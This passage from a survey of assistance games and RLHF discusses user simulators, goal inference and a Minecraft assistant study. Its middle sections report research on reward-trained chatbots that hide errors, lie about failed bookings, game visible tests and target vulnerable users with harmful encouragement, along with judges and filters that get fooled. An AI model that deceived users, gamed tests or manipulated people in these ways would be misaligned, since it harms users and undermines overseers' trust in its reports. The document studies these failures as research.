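$\Delta V$ is how much the proposal would improve things for the user, $d$ is how far it is from the current version, $\rho$ is how hard the user finds distant changes to evaluate, and $\kappa$ is how decisive they are. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, a user would accept a proposal with a gain of 3 at distance 1 about 94% of the time, but one with a gain of 8 at distance 6 only about 6%. An assistant whose model of the user lacked the distance term would take a rejection of the second proposal as strong evidence that the user wants something else.

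The user's response reveals most about $\rho$ when the proposal is one they will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues plot a case with $\rho = 0.5$ in which the gain equals the distance. Acceptance and rejection are equally likely at distance 2, but a response is most informative at about 3, where the user would accept only about 18% of the time. Responses to nearer proposals reveal little about $\rho$ because the penalty is small, and responses to much more distant ones reveal little because the user is almost certain to reject them whatever $\rho$ is.

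In the main test, an assistant could make five proposals to lead a simulated user along a corridor and down the correct one of four branches. When distant proposals were hard to evaluate, an assistant that always proposed the most valuable place never succeeded in 200 runs, while random proposals succeeded in 9.5% of runs. An assistant that inferred $\rho$ but considered only the user's next response succeeded in 21.5%, and one that also planned how each response would change its next proposal succeeded in 51.5%. When proposals were easier to evaluate, planning ahead did not improve results. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed. How to measure the "distance" of a real code change remains an open question.

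### Language models as simulated users

For a chatbot, the human model can be another language model that plays the user. This *user simulator* is usually a chatbot prompted to act like a person with a certain aim. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small chatbot (3 billion parameters), changing only the simulated user between copies.

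The set-up resembles an assistance game. The simulator receives a short description of what the user wants, which the assistant never sees, and the two talk for up to five turns. Two other language models, which see the description, then score the conversation, and the assistant learns from the score. All but one of the simulators were role-playing versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. The other was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

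In the main test, 283 people each chose a writing task and worked on it for at least five turns with two of the assistants side by side, picking the better response each time. The assistant trained with a role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play-trained assistant. Both results are modest but clearly above chance.

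Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with a checklist for a good answer:

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a personality description | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% |

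The fine-tuned user simulator had its largest advantage over plain role-play in creative writing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The fine-tuned simulator improved with model size, and the 32-billion-parameter version produced an assistant that satisfied 64.8% of items. Using stronger models for role-play brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that these models write more fluently but don't behave any more like users.

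The problem was hard to detect from training scores. With its own role-playing partner, the assistant's score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people didn't prefer it to the original. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5, so testing with an unfamiliar simulator ranked the two assistants correctly. But the original scored only 60.9 in the same test, so the judges still rated the first assistant 12 points above the original, an improvement that people in the writing study did not see.

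A simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment of the assistant's last response, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each reply. Another language model produced the training assessments by reading real WildChat conversations and inferring what the users thought. On 909 other conversations that real users had rated, the 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated at 0.40 with the users' own, compared with 0.30 for a role-playing model of the same size.

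Fine-tuning greatly improved prediction here too. Naous and colleagues report *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the cross entropy. On real users' messages, it was 13.4 for the 12-billion-parameter role-playing model, 3.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1 with the private assessments. The effect on assistants was much smaller. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench items before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing user and an outside judge, and 41.4% with the new simulator and its own ratings. Dropping the judge also cut the computation by more than half.

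That 1.6-point gap is far smaller than the 7.9-point gap between plain role-play and fine-tuning in Suh and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Naous and colleagues started every simulated conversation with a real user's message, a step that had closed part of the gap in the earlier work. They also used smaller models and didn't test the trained assistants with people, so the 283-person study remains the better evidence that the choice of simulator matters to users.

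People behave differently with different assistants, so recorded behaviour has a limitation that more data of the same kind can't remove. The Minecraft recordings show people working alone or with a human expert. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The assistant trained with that simulator still scored highest when they tested it with a second simulator, built from conversations with other assistants at other times, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. But an assistant also changes during training, and may start doing things that no recorded user responded to. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, or keeping simulated exchanges short and starting them partway through real conversations.

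## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF avoids much of this trouble with simulated people, because real people can judge the outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the need for an accurate human model is a drawback of assistance games. They think the effort is worthwhile because people's approval is a poor thing to reward. Their argument has four premises:

1. RLHF trains an assistant to produce outputs that people approve of.
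2. People can't see or check everything an assistant does, so a misleading output sometimes earns more approval than an honest one.
3. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, so an assistant gets little credit for a reply that pays off later, such as a clarifying question.
4. An assistance game rewards progress towards the person's true goal, added up over the whole interaction.

If all of this is right, RLHF gives an assistant a reason to mislead people and little reason to find out what they want. In an assistance game, an assistant gets no reward for merely looking successful, and a question is worth asking whenever the answer would improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

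### A coding assistant with hidden tests

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a program that should pass ten tests. The person runs five of them, the visible tests. The other five, the hidden tests, cover things the person cares about but won't check, such as what happens when a file is empty. The assistant could write a careful program that passes four visible tests and four hidden ones, or a showy program with special code for the cases the person is likely to try, which passes all five visible tests but only one hidden test.

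The person assumes that the hidden tests go about as well as the visible ones:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Person's estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Showy | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 10 | 6 |

If the person chooses between the programs by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, they prefer the showy one with probability $e^{10}/(e^{10} + e^{8}) \approx 0.88$, and RLHF trains the assistant to write more programs like it. In an assistance game where the goal $\theta$ is the full set of ten tests, the careful program earns 8 and the showy one earns 6. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that if the reward depends on tests the human can't see, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the human wouldn't notice.

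The person's estimate would be quite accurate for a program whose author didn't know which tests the person would run. But training on the person's approval makes the visible tests a bad guide to the hidden ones.

### What raters can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this. Let $s$ be everything that happens while the assistant works, $G(s)$ its true value to the person, and $o(s)$ the part the person sees. From $o(s)$ the person forms a belief $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about what happened, and judges the work by its average value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns

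$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s'),$$

which measures how good the work looks. For the showy program $G_{\text{obs}}$ is 10 and $G$ is 6.

Lang and colleagues call $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ the overestimation error and $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$ the underestimation error. They then define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a truly optimal policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* makes the work look better and increases the average overestimation error. The showy program does this, with an error of 4 compared with 0 for the careful one.
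- *Overjustification* reduces the average underestimation error but makes the work itself worse. An example is an assistant that prints a long log to prove it has installed a package, when the user would rather not have to read one.

Take a policy that looks as good as possible but isn't truly optimal, and compare it with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look as good as possible. If the same events always look the same to the person, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for its two average errors. By definition,

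$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal policy, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be higher. It must therefore have a higher $\bar E^+$, a lower $\bar E^-$, or both. A higher $\bar E^+$ with work that looks better is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar E^-$ with work that is worse is overjustification.

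The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one. That depends partly on how suspicious people are. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log might mean either a hidden failure or that the assistant never tried. If the user thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training favours hiding errors. If the user is suspicious enough, training no longer favours it, and in simulations the assistant switched to normal logging at exactly the predicted point. But suspicion also has a drawback, because an assistant whose good work goes unnoticed has a reason to produce the long logs.

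One remedy is to keep RLHF but correct its human model, so that training accounts for what the rater couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four small cases where ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal policy. The corrected version found the optimal policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the raters' choices didn't contain enough information. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the rater thinks the two equally likely. The rater's choices then depend only on the average value of the two outcomes. Values of 5 and 5 fit those choices as well as 0 and 10 do, and more comparisons of the same kind won't show which is right.

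### Chatbots that learn to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

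In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as though it had never tried to book.

In another setting, users talk about problems such as drug use. Some of them, whom the prompts describe as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, give a thumbs-up when it encourages the harmful behaviour. The others reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the chatbot before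 and after training.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. With the booking tool, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

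These experiments are good evidence that training teaches a chatbot to exploit bad feedback where it exists, even if it is rare. They provide little evidence of how much bad feedback real people give, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harmful replies and ran no tests with real users. The researchers also describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. This targeting is a particular danger of training on users' own ratings. When paid raters judge the replies instead, the chatbot normally has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

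### Asking, waiting and learning along the way

The premise about clarifying questions doesn't involve deception. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, with a 60% chance that they mean by surname and a 40% chance that they mean by the date each customer joined. Getting the right program at once is worth 1, or 0.9 if the user has to answer a question first. If the assistant guesses wrong and the user has to send the program back, the final result is worth 0.7.

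A rater who scores only the first reply will give a guess 0.6 on average and a question 0, because a question contains no program. Over the whole conversation, asking is worth 0.9. Guessing is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$ if the user always notices a mistake, and 0.6 if they never do. The assistant should therefore ask, and the case for asking is much stronger if the user might miss a mistake. In an assistance game, whether to ask depends on these values. If sending the program back were easier, so that the value of a corrected program rose from 0.7 to 0.8, guessing would be worth 0.92 with a user who always notices mistakes, and the assistant should guess.

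RLHF does not rule out questions either. A thoughtful rater can imagine how the conversation would continue and score a good question highly. The premise is therefore about what raters tend to do, and it would be false if they reliably thought ahead.

Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), look at a different separation, between learning a reward function and acting on it. In standard reward learning, an agent first learns the reward function from human feedback and then acts. In an assistance game, one policy does both, so it can choose when to learn. In their main example, a robot has to make a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling the person wants. The robot can make the dough, which every pie needs, then wait until the person is free and ask about the filling. An agent that has to finish learning before it acts can't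 follow this plan.

Joining learning and acting produces two other behaviours. The robot can put off a question until it knows the answer will matter, instead of asking about every situation that might come up. It can also learn from what the person does in the kitchen, without a separate feedback stage. Both demonstrations use toy problems in which the robot knows the human model, so they show what an optimal assistant would do, not what training will produce on a larger scale.

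The two approaches are also closer than this contrast suggests. As Lang and colleagues point out, RLHF can count as a special case of assistance in which the only human actions that carry information about the goal are judgements. Its human model is then the rule for how raters choose. Seen this way, the showy program wins because that model wrongly assumes that the rater can see everything. Other assistance games can also go wrong if their human model is inaccurate.

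### Four ways to reward an assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison changes two things at once, namely what the reward measures and how much of the interaction it covers. It helps to separate them:

| | One reply | Whole interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Usual RLHF | Multi-turn RLHF |
| **True goal** | Running all the tests on one program | Assistance game |

Multi-turn RLHF already exists. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024), which Laidlaw and colleagues cite, describes a method that uses preferences between whole conversations. A rater who compares whole conversations can see whether a question led to a better program, so this method addresses most of the complaint about how RLHF treats clarifying questions.

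Training on longer conversations doesn't deal with deception, since the reward is still approval, and it may even give the assistant more chances to influence the rating. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, a simulated user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, then enjoys it and gives better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks in its first reply because this improved the rating of the next one. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps. They expect it to increase as training methods improve.

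Hidden tests, however, don't require an assistance game. If the request contains everything the assistant needs to know, a developer can use ordinary reinforcement learning and run all ten tests on each program. This removes the showy program's advantage without requiring a human model. An assistance game becomes useful when the person knows something important that isn't in the request and the assistant has to learn it during the work.

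### Where the true goal comes from

A training program can reward an assistant for advancing a person's true goal only if someone has written that goal down. In Minecraft this is easy, because the program picks a blueprint and gives it to the simulated builder. Real people don't provide a complete description of what they want, and if they did, the assistant wouldn't need to infer it. The program therefore rewards the assistant for helping simulated people with known goals, in the hope that it will help real people in the same way.

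This protects the assistant from learning to flatter real users, since their approval never enters the training. But it also discards information that only real people can provide. Suppose the alternative to the showy program passes all ten tests but is so badly written that nobody could maintain it. A rater who reads the code may mark it down. An assistance game whose goals consist only of tests will give it full marks, because its designers forgot to include readability. So the "true" goal in training is another substitute for what the person wants, and RLHF can correct some omissions that an assistance game can't.

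For the many tasks that have no tests, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model could judge the finished conversation against a description of the task. They argue that this would reduce the incentive to deceive, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. That is plausible when the judge knows more than the user does. However, the assistant would then earn its reward by convincing the judge, so training can teach it to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly.

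There is some evidence that this happens. Suh and colleagues' judges, who knew what the simulated user wanted, rated one assistant well above the original, but people showed no detectable preference for it. Similarly, when the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging them, the filtering model let this through. That filter looked for harmful behaviour in general and didn't check whether users got what they had asked for, so a judge with the task description might have caught the problem. An informed judge should be harder to fool than a user, but it can still be fooled.

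### When hiding something helps

Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception". This is true of deception whose only purpose is to win approval, but an assistant may still have an incentive to conceal information, because concealment can sometimes lead to a better result.

Suppose a beginner gives up on a project 30% of the time when a warning appears, even a harmless one. A finished program passes ten tests and an abandoned one passes none, so the average number of tests passed is 7 if the assistant shows the warning and 10 if it hides it. An assistant that maximises this number has an incentive to conceal the warning and will do so. The assistance game gives it no reason not to unless the person's goal includes being told the truth. Whether hiding the warning counts as helpful is debatable.

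Even a perfectly rational person can be better off with an assistant that hides something. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) proves this for games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. In these games, an assistant that completely shares the person's goals must sometimes obstruct information to communicate something more important.

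An invented example shows how this can happen. A coding assistant knows whether last night's backup worked, but the user doesn't. The assistant can only leave a speed report on the user's screen or clear it. The report shows which of two settings is faster, and that information is worth 1 to the user. Releasing the program without a backup is worth −10. The best plan for the pair is to agree that an empty screen means "don't release". When the backup fails, the assistant should clear the screen, even though the report is accurate and useful.

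If the assistant could just write "the backup failed", it would have no reason to hide the report. The example therefore matters more for robots and background software than for chatbots. But it does complicate checking for deception, because a test that penalised an assistant whenever it withheld information would penalise this one for being helpful.

### The baselines in Minecraft

The Minecraft study did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues compare AssistanceZero with an action predictor and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that usually comes before RLHF. They give three reasons for stopping there:

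- RLHF usually deals with one agent acting alone, and the building game has a second player.
- With language models, raters typically compare conversations that differ only in the last reply. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to compare single actions, but more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up.
- In language models, SFT alone can often come close to the performance of RLHF.

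None of these reasons makes a comparison impossible. Raters don't have to compare single actions, and in the simple form of RLHF that Lang and colleagues analyse, they compare whole sequences of events. A rater could watch two one-minute recordings and say which assistant was more useful. The other player could be the same fixed human model that AssistanceZero trained with, which would make the problem a single-agent one. The third reason is weak here because the SFT assistant was almost no help, which left a lot of room for further training to improve it. A summary for general readers on the conference website says the rival assistant used "similar techniques to ChatGPT", which overstates the similarity because that assistant was trained without the RLHF stage.

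The action predictor corresponds to a pretrained language model or a code-completion tool. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues had the best behaviour-cloned human model play 10,000 games with houses from the training set. They removed the blueprint from the recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. In the game, the network carries out the action it predicts the human will take next.

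The researchers made the assistant more cautious by raising each action's probability to the power $1/0.3$ and rescaling. For example, if there are only two options, probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 79% and 21%. The assistant therefore builds when one block is clearly the most likely next step, and mostly does nothing when many different blocks are possible. Even a correct prediction saves the builder at most one action.

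To make the SFT assistant, the researchers trained the predictor further to imitate the expert player who had helped in nine of the recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of training settings, tested each over 100 games, retested the best 20 over 1,000 games, and kept the one whose assistant built the most. A lack of tuning therefore does not explain the assistant's weak result.

All three assistants then played with the piKL human model on houses from the test set:

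| Assistant | House completed | Human model's placements and removals | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained predictor | 89.8% | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model 66 actions, or 27%. The predictor saved it five and the SFT assistant four, which is too few to distinguish from no help. Laidlaw and colleagues say that each result comes from 1,000 games, but the margin of error for AssistanceZero is nearly three times as wide as the others, which would correspond to roughly 130 games if its results varied from game to game about as much as theirs. AssistanceZero's lead is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

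A bigger concern is that AssistanceZero had trained with this same piKL model, while the other two assistants had learned from the clone and from the recordings. The researchers had to test AssistanceZero with people to find out whether its advantage depended on this difference.

### The trial with sixteen people

Sixteen people took part, each building a different house from the test set five times. The first build was practice, to get used to the controls and the house. They then built it once under each of four conditions: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. None of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before.

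People get quicker at building a house they have built before, so the order of the conditions matters. The researchers used a *Latin square* design, which puts each condition in each position equally often. The trial was also single-blind, with participants told nothing about their assistants, including whether the three were different.

After each round with an assistant, participants rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The margins are 90% confidence intervals:

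| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

AssistanceZero closes about 60% of the gap between the SFT assistant and the expert. This better fits Laidlaw and colleagues' description of a sizeable remaining gap than their description elsewhere of AssistanceZero as nearly as helpful as the expert.

The researchers also counted how many blocks each person placed or broke to finish the house, and divided this by the same person's count when building alone. This adjusts for differences in house size and in how many mistakes people make. With AssistanceZero, people needed to place or break significantly fewer blocks than they did alone (one-sided t-test, $p < 0.05$). The paper plots the percentage changes but doesn't state the averages or the raw counts, so the size of the reduction is less clear than in the simulation.

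A one-sided test checks only for a reduction. This is reasonable for an assistant meant to save work, but the test is easier to pass than a two-sided one, under which the same result could have a $p$-value of up to 0.10. The test also compares AssistanceZero with having no assistant. The clearest evidence for how it compares with the SFT assistant is the helpfulness ratings, where the two confidence intervals are far apart.

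Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others that were wrong for the same reason. They said the SFT assistant wasn't helpful at all. An assistant can't easily learn to use corrections by imitating an expert who makes few mistakes, because it sees few corrections.

### How much the comparison can settle

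With sixteen people, the trial can detect a large difference in helpfulness but can estimate its size only roughly. Each person also judged all three assistants, so a rating may partly reflect which assistant came before. An average assistant will seem better after a useless one than after an expert. A Latin square balances the assistants' positions in the order, but it doesn't necessarily balance which assistant follows which.

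The difference in training data makes the comparison with SFT hard to interpret. If the nine games with an expert had the usual limit of 1,500 steps, they contained at most 13,500 expert actions. AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps, roughly 600 times as many, with a reward and the correct blueprint available at every step. The SFT assistant might have done much better with thousands of expert games, as language models do with large collections of good answers.

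This difference is partly an advantage of the method. AssistanceZero's human model came from the same 18 recorded games, and simulation with that model gave the assistant millions of steps of practice. Expert help is expensive to record, so a method that needs less of it is useful. But the advantage comes from practising with a simulated partner and a known goal. An RLHF assistant could also practise with that partner and get its reward from raters who watch the results. Without a comparison with such an assistant, it is impossible to say how much of the gain comes from rewarding the true goal and how much from the practice.

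The game also leaves out situations in which human approval differs from the true goal. The player can watch the assistant work, and the blueprint shows which blocks are wrong. Nothing in the game corresponds to a hidden test or a suppressed error message. Someone who rated the assistant after watching it build would probably give ratings close to the true reward, so RLHF might do well here without creating an incentive to deceive.

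Because the players can't talk to each other, the trial also doesn't test whether an assistance game leads to better questions.

Finally, each participant could see a fixed blueprint throughout. They didn't have to work out what they wanted, and the assistant couldn't change their goal. By contrast, some users in Williams and colleagues' simulations were undecided about trying smoking, and the chatbot earned its better ratings by influencing their decision.

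## Assistants that infer goals stated in language

The Minecraft player's goal was a grid of blocks, so the assistant could predict it one cell at a time. The goal of someone who asks a chatbot to help with a birthday dinner is more naturally written in words, such as "dinner for eight, no nuts, finished by ten".

Nobody can list every sentence that might describe what a person wants, so an assistant can't start with a complete set of goals and apply Bayes' rule to it. Nobody has reliable prior probabilities for such sentences either. The human model is also harder to build, because it must give the probability of a message like "something light, maybe?" under each goal. But language also lets the assistant ask questions, and it then has to decide when a question is worth the user's time.

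### Combining instructions with actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an earlier assistant that kept the fixed list of goals but used what a person says, as well as what they do, as evidence. In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but CLIPS can infer from the plates that they want three of each.

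CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both players and mentions only part of it. For each goal on the list, it does the following:

1. It works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
2. It picks out the important actions in the next part of the plan, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door, and considers the small subsets that the person might mention.
3. A language model estimates how likely someone would be to express each subset in the words the person used.
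4. CLIPS multiplies the result by the Boltzmann probability of the person's own moves, and updates its belief in the goal.

It excludes the assistant's own moves from the evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet moved might infer that the person's goal needed no help.

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a maze where the goal is one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 in a simulated home with between 6 and 12 possible goals. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal:

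| Evidence | Maze | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, given the rules and a picture | 0.29 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |

GPT-4V, a 2023 model that can read images, did little better in the maze than random guessing, which would score 0.25. Plans in the maze were 26% longer when the assistant used only the instruction and 68% longer when it used only the actions. The problems deliberately include ambiguous instructions, which probably makes the advantage larger than it would be in everyday use.

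CLIPS chooses its actions by QMDP, so it can hedge between possible goals. When someone asks it to unlock "the red door" and there are two, it picks the one that leads to more of the likely gems. But it can't ask which door the person means, and its method of checking every goal doesn't scale to long lists. Tan and colleagues left both problems to later work.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

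An assistant can work without a complete list of possible goals by keeping a short one and revising it during the conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* with a system called GOOD. A language model proposes goals that fit the conversation and removes those that no longer do. GOOD calculates how likely a message is under a given goal by prompting the model to play a person with that goal and measuring the probability that it would produce the user's words.

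The list also contains an "unspecified" goal, for which the model simulates a person without being told what they want. Suppose the other goals are cocoa and noodles, and the user says, "I'd like something refreshing." With made-up numbers, the model might give this sentence a probability of 0.0001 when simulating someone who wants cocoa, 0.00002 for noodles and 0.0004 with no goal specified. Because the probability is highest with no goal specified, GOOD generates new candidates, which might include lemonade. Bobu and colleagues' robot had a similar safeguard, the hypothesis that a person's push was unrelated to any of its known goals.

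The safeguard can fail to detect that the user's goal is missing from the list. If the user wants cake, which isn't listed, and says, "I'd like something sweet," cocoa may fit the remark better than "unspecified" does. GOOD then raises the probability of cocoa instead of searching for other goals.

A revised version, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), also replaces the single fixed $\theta$ with a changing set of goals. In this *open-universe assistance game*, the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks about allergies.

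This version ranks sets of goals by having the language model compare two at a time and pick the one that is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. In a tie, each set gets one win point if both seem likely, or one loss point if both seem unlikely. A set with $\alpha$ win points and $\beta$ loss points has a score of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The assistant acts on sets with a high score and a low variance, and can keep talking about the rest.

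These scores are a poor substitute for probabilities. A set that is always slightly more likely than the alternatives wins every comparison and scores 1, just as a nearly certain set would. Making more comparisons also reduces the variance, even if the user has said nothing new.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately, on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of candidates contained four rewordings of each of five answers, pairwise ranking put a correct one first every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely goal or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. But ranking can't help much if the right goal isn't on the list. When a language model had to propose the candidates, pairwise ranking was right 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that simply answered the question.

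In the full test, GOOD helped simulated users with grocery shopping, household robotics and programming. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat an assistant that planned from the conversation alone, at a slightly higher cost. This comparison favours GOOD because the best version for each domain was picked afterwards. Language models did the scoring, although in a small study human raters mostly ranked the methods in the same order. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but this was almost guaranteed because the scoring rules penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

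### Learning to infer goals without labels

Both versions of GOOD rely on a language model's existing ability to guess what people want. Training could improve that ability, but recordings of behaviour rarely come with a label for the person's goal. *MindZero* presents a way to train without labels. The model watches someone act, proposes several goals $\theta_i$ with probabilities $q_i$, and earns the reward

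$$\sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid \theta_i)\, P_0(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i.$$

The first sum is high when the proposed goals are plausible and would explain the person's actions. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly across the goals.

In a made-up case, the product in square brackets is 0.06 for "set the table" and 0.02 for "load the dishwasher":

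| Belief in "set the table" | Reward | Reward without the entropy part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.67 | −3.36 |
| 75% | −2.53 | −3.09 |
| 100% | −2.81 | −2.81 |

The full reward is highest at 75%, the probability Bayes' rule gives for a ratio of 0.06 to 0.02. Without the entropy part, the reward is highest when the model assigns a probability of 100%.

The method still needs a model of human behavior to calculate $P(\text{actions} \mid \theta_i)$. The researchers used a planner for this in a simple grid world and a language model in a simulated home. Any errors in their predictions of how people behave will carry over into the trained model.

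The home was the one Puig and colleagues had used, and their planner again turned the inferred goals into help. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025, sped up the simulated person by 2.3% before training and 19.1% after. Two much larger models without this training, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, reached 17.7% and 9.4%. They were tested in their fast modes because the helper had to respond in real time. The trained model's speedup fell to 5.2% without the entropy part, to 10.3% when it was allowed only one hypothesis, and to 17.0% without the prior. Without a prior, the model can earn reward by listing every object in the home as part of the goal, because such a goal would explain almost anything the person did.

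Twelve people then did four household tasks. The untrained model sped them up by 2.6% and the trained one by 19.7%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash reached 23.4%, which wasn't significantly different from the trained model's result, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The trained model learns only from actions and, like CLIPS, never generates questions for the user.

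### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An assistant that can ask questions needs a rule for when to stop asking. Many systems ask until they are confident enough about the goal, which ignores how much a wrong guess would matter. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, which compares the value of asking with the value of acting. The paper models the problem as an assistance game in which messages are actions, then fixes a model of the user to turn the game into an assistance POMDP.

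At each turn, in their question-answering tests, REVOIR goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights, so scores of 7 and 3 become 0.7 and 0.3.
3. The model drafts an answer and scores it against every intent. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
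4. It proposes five questions. For each question and each intent, it plays the user and replies. REVOIR then updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average over the replies, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it acts.

In symbols, with $b$ for the weights now and $b'$ for the weights after a reply,

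$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C,$$

where $C$ is the combined cost of the question and the reply. REVOIR asks when $V^{\text{ask}}(b) > V^{\text{act}}(b)$.

The weights aren't true probabilities, because a rare intent and a common one get the same weight if both fit the user's words perfectly. Prior probabilities enter mainly through which intents the model proposes.

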